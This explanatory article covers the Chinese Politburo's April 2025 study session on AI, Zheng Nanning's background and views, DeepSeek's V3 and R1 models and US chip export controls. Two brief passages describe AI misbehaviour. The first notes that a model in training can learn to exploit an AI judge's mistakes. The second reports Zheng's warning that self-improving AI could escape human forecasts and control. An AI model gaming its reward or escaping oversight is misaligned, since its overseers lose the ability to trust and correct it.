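# The Chinese Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI and Zheng Nanning's lecture

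## Politburo study sessions and the first one on AI, in 2018

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the 24 officials who lead the Chinese Communist Party, held a study session on artificial intelligence. Zheng Nanning, a computer-vision researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave a lecture, the officials discussed it, and Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, made a speech. Outsiders pay attention to the session because Xi rarely speaks about AI at length. An anonymous analyst in the newsletter ChinaTalk called the official summary of his remarks one of the "precious few utterances" on the subject that come from Xi himself.

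The meeting was a study session (集体学习, literally "collective study"), which the Politburo devotes to a single subject, usually with an outside expert. It was the 20th since this Politburo took office in October 2022 and the second ever on AI, after one on 31 October 2018. The Politburo had not held two sessions on any other subject in science and technology, according to *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025), a short note from the research firm Trivium China.

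### The institution

Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, traced the practice to law lectures that senior officials arranged in the 1980s in Zhongnanhai, the party and government headquarters compound in central Beijing. Some of those officials, including Xi's father, had spent years in jail without trial under Mao and wanted the leadership to learn some law. Hu Jintao widened the range of subjects and made the sessions regular when he became general secretary in 2002. The first took place on 26 December that year, Mao's birthday, and Gore thinks Hu chose the date deliberately. Lower-level party committees hold their own sessions, at least one a quarter under 2010 guidelines.

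The sessions take place less than once a month, although some descriptions call them monthly. Tanaka (2014), in *党中央政治局集団学習の概要*, a Japanese summary of a Xinhua article, put the average interval since 2002 at 40-odd days. The sessions have since become less frequent. The party's own table, People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, lists 25 between October 2022 and April 2026, or one every 53 days. CSIS, a Washington think tank, dates the 27th session to 30 July 2026.

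Under Hu, a session lasted two hours: 80 minutes of lecturing, usually shared between two speakers, half an hour of questions and discussion, and ten minutes of closing remarks by the general secretary. The usual venue is Huairen Hall in Zhongnanhai. Participants sit around a large oval table in order of rank, with the general secretary at the far end and the lecturer facing him. Ministers and department heads also attend, and lecturers who spoke to a Chinese business daily in 2010 put the audience at 50 or 60. Their recollections appear in Zhengzhou Evening News' *政治局集体学习揭秘* ("Politburo Group Study Sessions Revealed", 2010).

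Xi kept the basic format but cut the usual number of lecturers from two to one and brought in more serving officials. Scholars gave all the lectures in Hu's first term, whereas Xi invited 35 non-scholars in his own first term. At least four of the first 25 sessions held by the current Politburo had no lecturer, and members either studied on their own and then compared notes or took turns to speak. Xi also talks for longer. Gore estimated from the published texts and Xi's slow reading style that his speech at his first session, in November 2012, took 45 to 50 minutes, and one on Marxist political economy in 2015 took close to half an hour. These estimates assume that Xi delivered roughly what the party later printed. Gore concluded that the sessions had been a real attempt at learning under Hu but were turning into a venue for "policy signalling or political charade".

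Even so, the sessions have come to cover technology more often. By Gore's count, only five of the 120 sessions between 2002 and 2017 dealt with science and technology, compared with four of the next 24, up to October 2020. Those four included one each on big data, AI, blockchain and quantum technology.

### How a lecture is made

The lecturers interviewed in 2010 said that top leaders sometimes choose a session's subject themselves. Otherwise, they said, a team in the party's General Office, which runs the leadership's daily business, picks one from current issues and sends it up for approval. Gore, drawing on a 2011 Chinese magazine article, adds that Politburo members can propose subjects from their own portfolios. The Central Policy Research Office, the party's in-house policy staff, then works with the relevant ministries and institutes to find a speaker. Gore presumes that the same office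 also vets the speaker and the lecture text, but no official description of that step is public.

The speakers' preparation is better documented. Zhao Shukai, a researcher at a government think tank, got an unexpected call from the General Office in the summer of 2006 and lectured on grassroots democracy four months later. Qin Yaqing of China Foreign Affairs University described four months of work and several mock seminars for a 45-minute talk on world politics in 2004. According to ChinaTalk, a professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 reported preparing for more than three months, and there are up to three dress rehearsals. The lecturer's university or institute often assembles a team to help with research, and the organisers set requirements even for voice, speed and facial expression. Zhou Yezhong, the constitutional lawyer who spoke at the first session in 2002, had only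 15 days to prepare, so the longer preparation seems to have been introduced as the sessions became established.

After so many officials have reviewed a lecture, it is unlikely to surprise the people who ordered it. It may review controversies in the field, and it normally ends with policy recommendations, but party staff have already approved them. A lecture is therefore better evidence of what the leadership was willing to hear than of an expert changing its mind. This is even more true under Xi, because he closes the session with an authoritative statement on the lecturer's subject.

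Some lecturers remember the sessions differently. Zhang Li, an education ministry official who spoke in 2006, recalled a heated discussion about poor rural schools, after which the government raised subsidies for poor rural students and some teacher-training universities waived tuition. In 2004, Hu asked Qin the first question, which was about financial security, and later discussed it with him privately. These accounts suggest that the sessions were not always just for show. But they come from people with some motive to believe that their lectures mattered, and they all date from Hu's years.

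In 2007, the scholar Yiyi Lu wrote that besides teaching the leaders, the study sessions send signals to lower officials, build consensus at the top, help advance policy and improve the leaders' image. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute made a similar point about the 2025 session in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments. He said that experts inform the leaders, and Xi lets industry and the bureaucracy know what he prefers.

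Officials do pay attention to the study sessions. The Politburo studied blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, in October 2019, and in 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology quoted the session in its guidance on blockchain. This shows officials using Xi's words as authority, but not that the session produced the guidance. The General Office picks subjects that are already under discussion, so the ministry may well have been preparing a policy before the session, and any ministry writing on blockchain afterward would have wanted to quote Xi either way. ChinaTalk also mentions a July 2023 session on "governance of military affairs", five months before the ouster of nine generals, but the timing alone doesn't show that the session led to the ouster. Sometimes the Politburo studies a policy that the government has already announced.

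### The session of 31 October 2018

The Politburo's first study session on AI, in October 2018, dealt with a policy that was already settled. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The lecturer at the session was Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who also sat on the advisory committee that the government had set up to help carry out the plan. He was therefore well placed to explain the policy, and ChinaTalk presumes that the session was meant to clarify how officials should interpret and implement it.

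The record of the session is a readout, the official summary of a closed meeting, which the state news agency Xinhua published and DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) put into English. Xi described AI as a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning that it pulls other technologies along, and as a means for China to gain the initiative in global technological competition. *学习手记丨习近平总书记指引人工智能发展与治理* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a Xinhua article on Xi's guidance on AI, still led with these lines nearly eight years later.

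Xi wanted scientists doing basic research to push into the "no man's land" at the frontier and make breakthroughs in theories, methods, tools and systems. He linked this work to reducing China's dependence on others, saying the country should look hard at its shortcomings and make sure that critical and core AI technologies were "firmly grasped in our own hands". He also asked for more training of specialists, from top researchers to younger talent.

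Applications take up far more of the text. Xi named China's huge quantities of data and large market as advantages, and called for development "guided by demand and driven by the market". He wanted AI to raise productivity across agriculture, industry and services as the economy moved away from fast growth for its own sake. He then listed uses in daily life and government: schools, hospitals, transport, housing, care for old and disabled people, smart cities, public security, and systems to help officials make decisions.

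Safety comes up near the end of the readout, in two sentences. Xi first called for stronger analysis and prevention of potential risks, to protect the people's interests and national security and to keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable", a phrase the party still uses. The Chinese word translated as "secure", 安全, also means "safe". He then called for research on legal, ethical and social questions, and for corresponding laws, institutions and ethical principles. Xi treated managing risk as a condition of developing AI, but he worded it loosely. The readout mentions no specific danger, such as AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop. The two sentences directly follow a passage urging wider use of AI in policing and administration.

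It is impossible to tell how much of this came from Gao. The readout has one sentence about him, which says that he explained the issue and offered opinions and suggestions. ChinaTalk points out that in 2021 he co-wrote a paper on technical countermeasures to the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work), and takes this as a sign that the leadership picks experts who worry about risk. But the paper came three years after the lecture, so it is weak evidence of what he told the Politburo.

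This kind of secrecy is typical of the Politburo but not of Chinese politics in general. Tan Tieniu, a computer-vision specialist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured on AI to the standing committee of the national legislature, and the text of his lecture is public. DigiChina published it in English as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

### What reaches the public

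Xinhua's readouts of study sessions typically give the subject, the lecturer's name and excerpts from the general secretary's speech, but leave out the discussion. The sentence on the lecturer is close to a formula. In the party's table of sessions, nearly every outside expert, whether on energy, religion or employment, "explained the issue and put forward suggestions for work", after which the members "listened attentively" and held a discussion. Zheng's entry for April 2025 reads the same way, so it doesn't show how the members received his lecture. The useful information is in the excerpts from Xi's speech, which party officials selected for publication.

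Officials and party members across the country then study the readout of a session. For example, Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) put the April 2025 readout third on its list of required political reading for staff and students that May. The optional reading included an article by Gao Wen on Xi's statements about AI.

*Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, sometimes prints the general secretary's speech from a session, after a delay that varies widely. Xi's November 2015 speech on Marxist political economy appeared in August 2020. His speech at the October 2024 session on culture appeared in April 2025 as *加快建设文化强国* (2025), and his speech at the January 2026 session on the industries of the future appeared after only four months as *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026). In the culture speech, for example, Xi states the purpose of the session, concedes that cultural policy has "many shortcomings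 and weak points", and then works through five numbered headings. He includes a line on balancing development and security in response to generative AI. A note at the end gives the date and the session.

No comparable text of the April 2025 speech on AI had been found by December 2026. Official English-language sites carried only a Xinhua news report, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). In June 2026 *Qiushi* ran a compilation of Xi's remarks on education, science and talent from December 2012 to April 2026, which may include a passage from the AI session. The announcement, Xinhua's *第12期《求是》杂志发表习近平总书记重要文章* (2026), does not list the occasions on which he made the remarks. When Wang and Zhang quoted Xi's instructions on chips, software and basic research a month later, they used the phrases that Xinhua had released in April 2025.

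## December 2024 to April 2025: DeepSeek's models and US chip controls

In the winter before the study session, DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released two models that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. It had trained them on chips that the American company Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls, which require a licence to sell advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. The US government had tightened those controls several times since 2022 and did so again in the weeks before the Politburo met.

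### The controls before DeepSeek's breakthrough

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Sellers now needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, or parts for a supercomputer there. The rules also covered the equipment China would need to make such chips itself. Officials would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories making advanced processors (at 16 or 14 nanometres and below) or advanced memory. The equipment rules applied at once and the chip rules from 21 October.

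Nvidia responded with versions of its best chips that stayed just inside the limits, including the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), explains that the main difference was the speed at which chips in the same machine exchange data, which Nvidia cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Slow links delay the training of large models because developers spread the work over many chips that constantly share results and have to wait for them.

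Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without a licence for less than a year. On 17 October 2023 the US government announced a rule that extended the licence requirement to it. Nvidia (2023) listed the affected products in a filing to the US securities regulator, including the H800, the older A800 and the RTX 4090, a graphics card popular with gamers. China had once supplied as much as a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but Fortune (2024) reported that its share was in the mid-single digits by early 2024. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to comply with the new limits.

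In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended its export controls to more types of chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. These rules targeted the ability of Chinese firms such as Huawei to build substitutes for Nvidia's chips more than China's purchases from Nvidia.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek released V3 later that month. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. V3 uses only 37 billion of these for each token (a word or piece of a word), whereas an ordinary, or "dense", model uses all its parameters.

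It does this by dividing most of its layers into small networks called experts. Each of these layers has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 others. A router in each layer scores the 256 for their fit with the token, picks the best eight, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. If the router kept picking the same few experts, the rest would learn little and some chips would sit idle, so after each training step DeepSeek made overloaded experts slightly less likely to be picked and underused ones more likely. Zhao and colleagues estimate that V3 needs about 250 billion calculations per token in training, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, a dense one with 405 billion parameters.

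*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traced the idea to a Google translation model of 2020 and pointed out that DeepSeek had published its own approach in January 2024. DeepSeek's engineering to get around the H800's slow connections between chips stood out more. The experts sit on different machines, so picking eight of them for every token creates a lot of traffic. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four machines, ran calculation and communication at the same time, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. It also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory needed and can in theory double the speed.

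DeepSeek's famous cost figure of $5.576 million comes from a short table in the technical report and is based on an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour (one chip working for one hour). The main training run, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 and final tuning took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, on which the main run would take about 54 days, consistent with the company's "less than two months".

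But the figure is the cost of one successful run. DeepSeek stated plainly that it left out earlier research and test runs. The figure also uses an assumed hourly rental price for the chips rather than what the company spent on buying hardware, and it excludes salaries. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, and the table doesn't include the cost of developing that model. News reports nevertheless compared the figure with the total investments of American companies, which cover all of these costs.

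### R1 and the reaction to it

DeepSeek followed with R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released the first well-known one, o1, a few months earlier, but had not explained in detail how it trained the model. DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a reward tells it how well it did. DeepSeek used problems whose answers a program can check. For a maths question, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for a coding task it runs the code against tests. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm judged each answer against the rest of its group:

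advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the right ones more likely, but limits how far the model can move in one step. DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself. It also avoided using a second AI model to judge answers to these problems, because a model in training can learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

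An experimental version trained only in this way, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school maths competition. Its answers grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. They also mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training for R1 itself. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, compared with 79.2% for o1, but o1 scored higher on graduate-level science questions. The work on top of V3 cost $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. The method's main limit is that it needs problems with checkable answers, so DeepSeek had to train R1 differently for tasks such as writing.

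Investors reacted a week later, on 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% and the company lost $589 billion in market value, according to an AFP report in Channels TV's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares* (2025). NBC DFW reported that no US company had ever lost so much market value in a day.

China's leaders noticed DeepSeek before investors did. On 20 January its founder, Liang Wenfeng, took part in a meeting where Premier Li Qiang heard comments on the government's draft annual work report. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, so officials must have invited him because of V3 or earlier work. On 17 February he and other business leaders met Xi.

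### Had the controls failed?

Many people took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed, because a company with limited access to chips had nearly caught up with American labs. The limits may even have pushed it to become more efficient. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that the controls shut American firms out of the Chinese market and encourage Chinese companies to develop their own chips, as Fortune (2025) reported. Huang has a commercial interest in looser rules, but he could still be right about the incentive.

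Others concluded the opposite, that a shortage of computing power was still holding Chinese labs back. One argument for this view is that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy without a licence until the rule of October 2023. V3 is therefore evidence of a gap in the 2022 rules and reveals little about the rules that closed it. A policy group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story, also argued that the V3 cluster probably breached the separate restriction on chips for supercomputers, though no official finding supports this.

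Computing power still matters when methods are efficient. A lab with DeepSeek's techniques and ten times as many chips could train a larger model, run more experiments or serve more users. Zhao and colleagues described scale as central to progress and noted that reasoning models were increasing demand for computing. They contrasted their 2,048 chips with the clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands at companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. They also listed Alibaba and ByteDance among these companies, so not every Chinese developer was working at DeepSeek's scale.

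The second reading fits the evidence better, at least up to April 2025. DeepSeek showed how much a skilled team could do with chips bought before the gap in US controls closed, but nobody yet knew how well Chinese labs would do once those chips were out of date. Under either reading, the practical conclusion for Chinese leaders was much the same, because even a successful company depended on a foreign supplier that Washington could cut off. At the study session, Xi called for chips and software that China could control itself.

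### From January to the day of the session

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued another set of chip rules, the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world. According to the newsletter Sinocism's summary, it divided countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy with few restrictions, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and the US would continue to shut out China and others under American arms embargoes. The framework would have made it harder for Chinese companies to get computing power through third countries. It had not taken effect by the time of the April session, but Chinese officials still had to plan for it then, as the Trump administration did not drop it until May. Triolo, in DigiChina's collection of comments, described it as an attempt to isolate China from AI development elsewhere and give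 Washington a veto over where advanced systems are built.

The Chinese government was meanwhile promoting wider use of AI across industry and services, mainly through its "AI Plus" programme, which first appeared in the government's 2024 work report. The March 2025 report kept the programme and added references to large models and to embodied intelligence, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world, as in robots and vehicles. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, called the sharper focus on AI predictable after the attention to DeepSeek (*AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). The planning ministry also announced a venture fund for AI and other new technologies.

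Relations with the United States got much worse in April. President Trump announced sweeping tariffs on the 2nd, and by the 12th the two countries had raised duties on most of each other's goods to well over 100%.

The US government next restricted the H20, telling Nvidia on 9 April that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely (Nvidia, 2025). Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia disclosed this on 15 April and warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In the results it published in May, Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion.

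The requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (the speed at which it can fetch data from memory) or its speed in exchanging data with other chips. Memory often limits a model more than calculating power does, because the model produces text one token at a time and has to fetch a lot of data for each. Reasoning models like R1 write especially long answers, so the measure threatened China's ability to run them for large numbers of users, as well as to train new models.

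On 25 April, the Politburo met to discuss the economy before its study session that afternoon. The official summary of the meeting covered the trade conflict, support for struggling companies and interest rate cuts, and called for faster work on AI Plus. The Politburo normally reviews the economy in April, so the meeting doesn't explain why the members went on to study AI.

### Did DeepSeek prompt the session?

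ChinaTalk called DeepSeek the "obvious" reason for the session. It argued that if party staff began organising the session in January, a few months of preparation would lead to April. Triolo linked the timing to both DeepSeek and the leaders' growing concern about US controls.

Lecturers have usually described three or four months of preparation, which would put the choice of subject between late December and late January, when DeepSeek released V3 and R1. The latest date in that range, 25 January, is two days before Nvidia's shares fell sharply. If that estimate is right, party staff may have chosen AI because of the models or the attention they were getting in China, rather than because of the panic on Wall Street.

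By the same reasoning, the H20 measure was almost certainly not the trigger. Nvidia disclosed it only ten days before the session, and the shortest preparation any lecturer has described took 15 days. The April tariffs are also an unlikely trigger, since Trump announced them only 23 days before the session and lecturers have usually had months to prepare. Both could still have influenced Xi's speech, since his staff could revise it much later than they could choose a subject and a lecturer.

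However, the timing is weak evidence of DeepSeek's influence, because AI would have been a natural topic without it. The Politburo hadn't held a session on AI for more than six years, during which ChatGPT had changed the field. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee had called for a system to oversee AI safety, and Xi brought up AI risks again at the Politburo's session on public security on 28 February 2025. The choice of lecturer isn't clear evidence of DeepSeek's influence either. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted in DigiChina that Zheng's field is computer vision and pattern recognition, not the language models that had made DeepSeek famous, and that the official summary never mentions such models.

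Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in the same collection that DeepSeek's success had not changed China's AI strategy. Her argument is compatible with ChinaTalk's view, since the leadership could have called the session because of DeepSeek and used it to restate existing policy. DeepSeek is the most likely single reason for the timing, but no official has explained the choice of subject, and no public source gives the date party staff first contacted Zheng.

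## Zheng Nanning and what is known of the lecture

The official record of Zheng's lecture is two stock sentences in Xinhua's readout: he lectured on the subject and made "suggestions for work" (工作建议), and the Politburo members listened carefully and held a discussion. The full English text of the readout in Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* has "policy recommendations" instead, which sounds more definite than the Chinese.

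No text or slides of the lecture have become public, so anyone who describes what Zheng told the Politburo is inferring it from his career, research and other talks.

### A career in Xi'an

Zheng earned his first two degrees at Xi'an Jiaotong University and then a doctorate in engineering at Keio University in Japan in 1985, according to his Xi'an Jiaotong profile. In 1986 he and Xuan Guorong, his master's supervisor, founded Xi'an Jiaotong's Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics. Geopolitechs calls it the first institution in China devoted to AI research. Zheng was still its director in July 2026.

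Zheng's main fields are computer vision, which involves getting computers to interpret images, and pattern recognition, which involves sorting data such as pictures or sounds into categories. Driverless cars need both, and he started a competition for these cars called the China Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge. Its nickname is the "Whampoa Military Academy" of Chinese autonomous driving, after the school that trained many of the country's generals in the 1920s.

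He has also spent decades advising the state. He was chief scientist for information science in the 863 Program, a long-running government technology programme, and sat on the first expert committee advising the leadership on the spread of information technology. From 2008 he headed the experts guiding a national research programme on how computers process sound and images. He was president of his university from 2003 to 2014 and a delegate to three party congresses, as Concordia AI noted in its newsletter on the session, *AI Safety in China #20*.

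Zheng also knew the previous lecturer, Gao Wen. With 14 others, they co-wrote *人工智能的回顾与展望* (Wu, Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2018), a review of the state of AI research and its uses in manufacturing. It was submitted in March 2018, seven months before Gao lectured to the Politburo.

Teaching is the other large part of his work. He led the creation of one of China's first undergraduate degrees in AI, and he heads the AI part of the Education Ministry's "101 Plan", which produces core courses and textbooks for universities. The first materials, released in July 2025, included textbooks on computer vision and introductory AI, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *Ministry of Education's 101 Plan accomplishments in industrial intelligence released at XJTU* (2025).

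### Hybrid-augmented intelligence

Zheng directs a national laboratory for "hybrid-augmented intelligence", his term for AI that includes either a person or a model of how people think. Zheng, Liu, Ren and colleagues set out the idea in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence* (2017), published in *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering*. They argued that no machine, however intelligent, can completely replace people, because the problems people face are too uncertain and open-ended.

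In the "human-in-the-loop" form, a person takes part in the system's decisions. For example, a program that looks for tumours in medical scans could give each answer a confidence score and send the scans with low scores to a doctor. Suppose it sends the doctor 100 scans out of 1,000. If the program would misread 1% of the 900 it keeps and 30% of the 100 it sends, it would make 39 mistakes without the doctor. If the doctor misreads 5% of those 100, the total falls to 14. The doctor's answers can also serve as new training examples. But this depends on accurate confidence scores, because the doctor never sees a scan that the program misreads but gives a high score.

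The other form, based on cognitive computing, doesn't need a person at the controls. Its designers build a model of some part of human thinking, such as memory, intuition or causal reasoning, into the machine. Zheng later described a driverless car along these lines, in a talk that the blog Data Thinking Notes, in *How Machine Behavior and Embodied Intelligence Shape the Future of Autonomous Driving*, summarised. The car builds a "cognitive map" of the drivable space, signs, obstacles and pedestrians, with estimates of what the others on the road intend to do. It then uses value iteration, a standard planning method, to choose a path. In its simplest form, the method repeats this calculation for every position on the map until the numbers stop changing:

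value of a position = the highest result, over all possible moves, of (reward for the move + 0.9 × value of the next position)

The discount, 0.9 in this example, makes quicker routes more attractive. If reaching the destination gives a reward of 10 and other moves give nothing, positions one, two and three moves away are worth 10, 9 and 8.1, and the car moves toward the higher values. A large penalty for entering a space where a pedestrian is about to step makes the car wait or steer around it. The planning is ordinary arithmetic, but the map resembles human thinking because an experienced driver also reacts to what a pedestrian seems likely to do.

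The 2017 argument for keeping people involved was that machines cannot cope with an uncertain world alone. This is a concern about machines' competence rather than loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that people can no longer direct or stop.

### What Zheng said before the session

In 2016 Zheng was already calling for basic research and practical applications to be pursued together, which he described as "grabbing with both hands", according to ChinaTalk. He has also said that scientists under heavy pressure to produce results feel "like ants on a hot wok" and choose less ambitious projects.

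Between 2016 and 2021, Zheng repeatedly named three challenges for AI: learning "without teachers", perceiving and understanding the world as people do, and having self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its own situation and behaviour. According to ChinaTalk, language models have arguably met the first. Developers initially train them on unlabelled text, using the next word as the right answer. Zheng listed self-awareness as a goal, though many people who worry about advanced AI would regard a self-aware machine as a hazard.

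Zheng called AI a double-edged sword and said that technology had been used in the past to "stymie societal development and even cause disasters for ...". He wanted philosophers, lawyers and scholars in the humanities to help deal with the dangers, and he asked scientists neither to exaggerate what AI could do nor to play down its progress.

The talk with the driverless car, on machine behaviour and embodied intelligence, dates from 2023. Data Thinking Notes opened its summary of the talk by mentioning the Politburo session, so a reader could easily mistake the talk for the Politburo lecture. The summary is also second-hand, so its outline is safer to rely on than its wording.

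Zheng started with a road junction, where pedestrians, cyclists and drivers constantly guess what the others will do. He said programmers can't write a rule for every case because nobody can list all the conditions an action depends on or all its possible effects. For instance, a car turning at a green light needs a clear road and working brakes, and its turn may make a cyclist swerve. He contrasted this with an experiment in which a child of about 18 months spontaneously helped an adult open a cabinet. He proposed training machines in simulation first, then letting them learn in a particular body, with people guiding them by demonstration and correction.

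When Zheng discussed safety, he mostly meant road safety. He said a driverless fleet would need about 440 million kilometres of testing to show that it matched human drivers' record on deaths. The number fits a common statistical rule. American drivers cover roughly 150 million kilometres per death, and a fleet has to drive about three times that far without one to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. Testing at that scale would take years on real roads, so he favoured simulation, which can also produce rare accidents on demand. He also mentioned that general AI would raise ethical, social and legal problems, but the summary gives no detail on them.

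### What he said afterwards

Eleven weeks after the session, Zheng and four colleagues at his institute submitted a paper on robots and other embodied AI to a Chinese Academy of Engineering journal. In *Embodied Intelligence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models a central place, explaining that a model can turn an instruction in ordinary language into a plan and help a robot interpret its sensor data. They praised DeepSeek for combining open models with closed products. But they warned that large models are "black boxes" whose decisions are hard to explain or predict, which makes a robot harder to control in the open world.

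Their policy advice included long-term funding for basic research, shared computing power and an open-source platform under Chinese control, so that developers would no longer depend on the terms of American sites such as GitHub. Xi had called for stronger basic research and independent technology in April. Zheng may have recommended these policies to the Politburo, or he may have taken them from Xi's speech. Chinese scientists had also been asking for better research funding for years, so both men could have got the idea elsewhere.

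Zheng's clearest warning about advanced AI came later that month at the World AI Conference (WAIC), held each July in Shanghai. His keynote described a move from "model-driven" to "intent-driven" AI, meaning systems that understand goals, make plans, grasp cause and effect and work with other AI agents. One slide dealt with safety and governance. He said that AI was showing an ability to improve itself and that, once it controlled its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". The worry is that a model that improves its own training produces a better model, which can improve the training again, until people can't keep up. He added that companies or countries might gain a temporary advantage by deploying AI quickly, but would probably sacrifice explainability and human oversight.

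Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) highlighted this warning in its account of the conference because of the April lecture. It also said that Zheng had not previously spoken publicly about the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems).

Zheng gave a more sceptical account of current models on 2 July 2026, in a lecture at the China Executive Leadership Academy Pudong, a Shanghai school for officials. Yu Yan (2026) reported the lecture in *郑南宁院士谈具身智能* for the news site The Paper. Zheng described a modern AI model as a complicated mathematical function that developers fit to statistical patterns in data, so that it can, for example, take in a piece of text and predict the next word. To predict well, he said, a model has to pick up grammar, meaning, knowledge and patterns of reasoning, which is why it seems to think. But he argued that it doesn't understand the world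 as people do and, above all, lacks causal reasoning. He blamed this for "hallucinations", fluent statements that are false or invented, but noted that some models had begun to check their own answers.

A robot that has learned which things occur together, but not what causes what, may choose the wrong action even when its predictions are good. For example, it could use the sight of umbrellas to predict wet streets, but handing out umbrellas would not make it rain. Still, describing a model as a function fitted to data doesn't settle how well it can reason about causes, since Zheng himself said that such fitting teaches the model patterns of reasoning.

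He also objected to investors equating embodied intelligence with humanoid robots, which he called only one way of achieving it. Any system that senses its surroundings, acts and learns from the result would count. When someone from a manufacturing company asked about practical uses, he described a factory system that monitors production settings and sensors, checks products against their specifications and feeds information about faults found after sale back into design. Yu's report doesn't mention loss of control. The Pudong lecture is still consistent with the WAIC warning, because Zheng could think both that current models are limited and that later ones might become dangerous.

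### Why did the party choose him?

No official has explained why Zheng was chosen, and outside specialists disagree about what his selection means. In DigiChina's collection of comments, Helen Toner called him an "old-school machine learning researcher" and took his selection as a further sign that the Politburo had no special interest in generative AI or language models. She was drawing on Concordia AI, which made the milder claim that the choice suggested a focus broader than general-purpose frontier models. Concordia added that Zheng had rarely discussed large models in public.

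His research record supports both descriptions of him, but the conclusion about the Politburo is less certain. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the 2025 paper through an advisory project on strategy for generative AI and embodied intelligence. The project's number, 2024-XZ-14, suggests it began in 2024. If so, Zheng was probably already working on policy for generative AI when party staff chose him, though he seldom spoke about it.

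Doubts about language models were also common among senior Chinese scientists. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found many who thought it unwise to rely on them as the only route to human-level AI. A later study, *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), reported that many leading researchers saw interaction with the physical world as a way forward. Tan Tieniu, who had lectured the legislature on AI, called embodied intelligence the only way for AI to develop sustainably. A lecturer with Zheng's background could therefore have told the Politburo a good deal about language models while arguing that they were not enough.

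ChinaTalk's anonymous author thinks that party staff look for someone who will say what Xi expects, and that Zheng fits Xi's priorities closely. Computer vision matters for state surveillance, embodied intelligence for upgrading industry, and Zheng's work on degrees and textbooks for training more specialists. The author also mentions Zheng's enthusiasm for exercise, which matches Xi's wish for a fitter society. The one surprise is Zheng's Japanese doctorate, since foreign study has become something of a liability for people working with the Chinese government.

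The match on embodied intelligence is plausible. Staff had probably approached Zheng before the government added the subject to its March 2025 work report, so both decisions may have come from the same interest. But embodied intelligence and robots don't appear by name in the readout, and neither do language models. If that omission counts against language models as a focus of the session, it counts against embodied intelligence too. Zheng's career is also long enough to match many possible priorities, so a fit is easy to find in hindsight.

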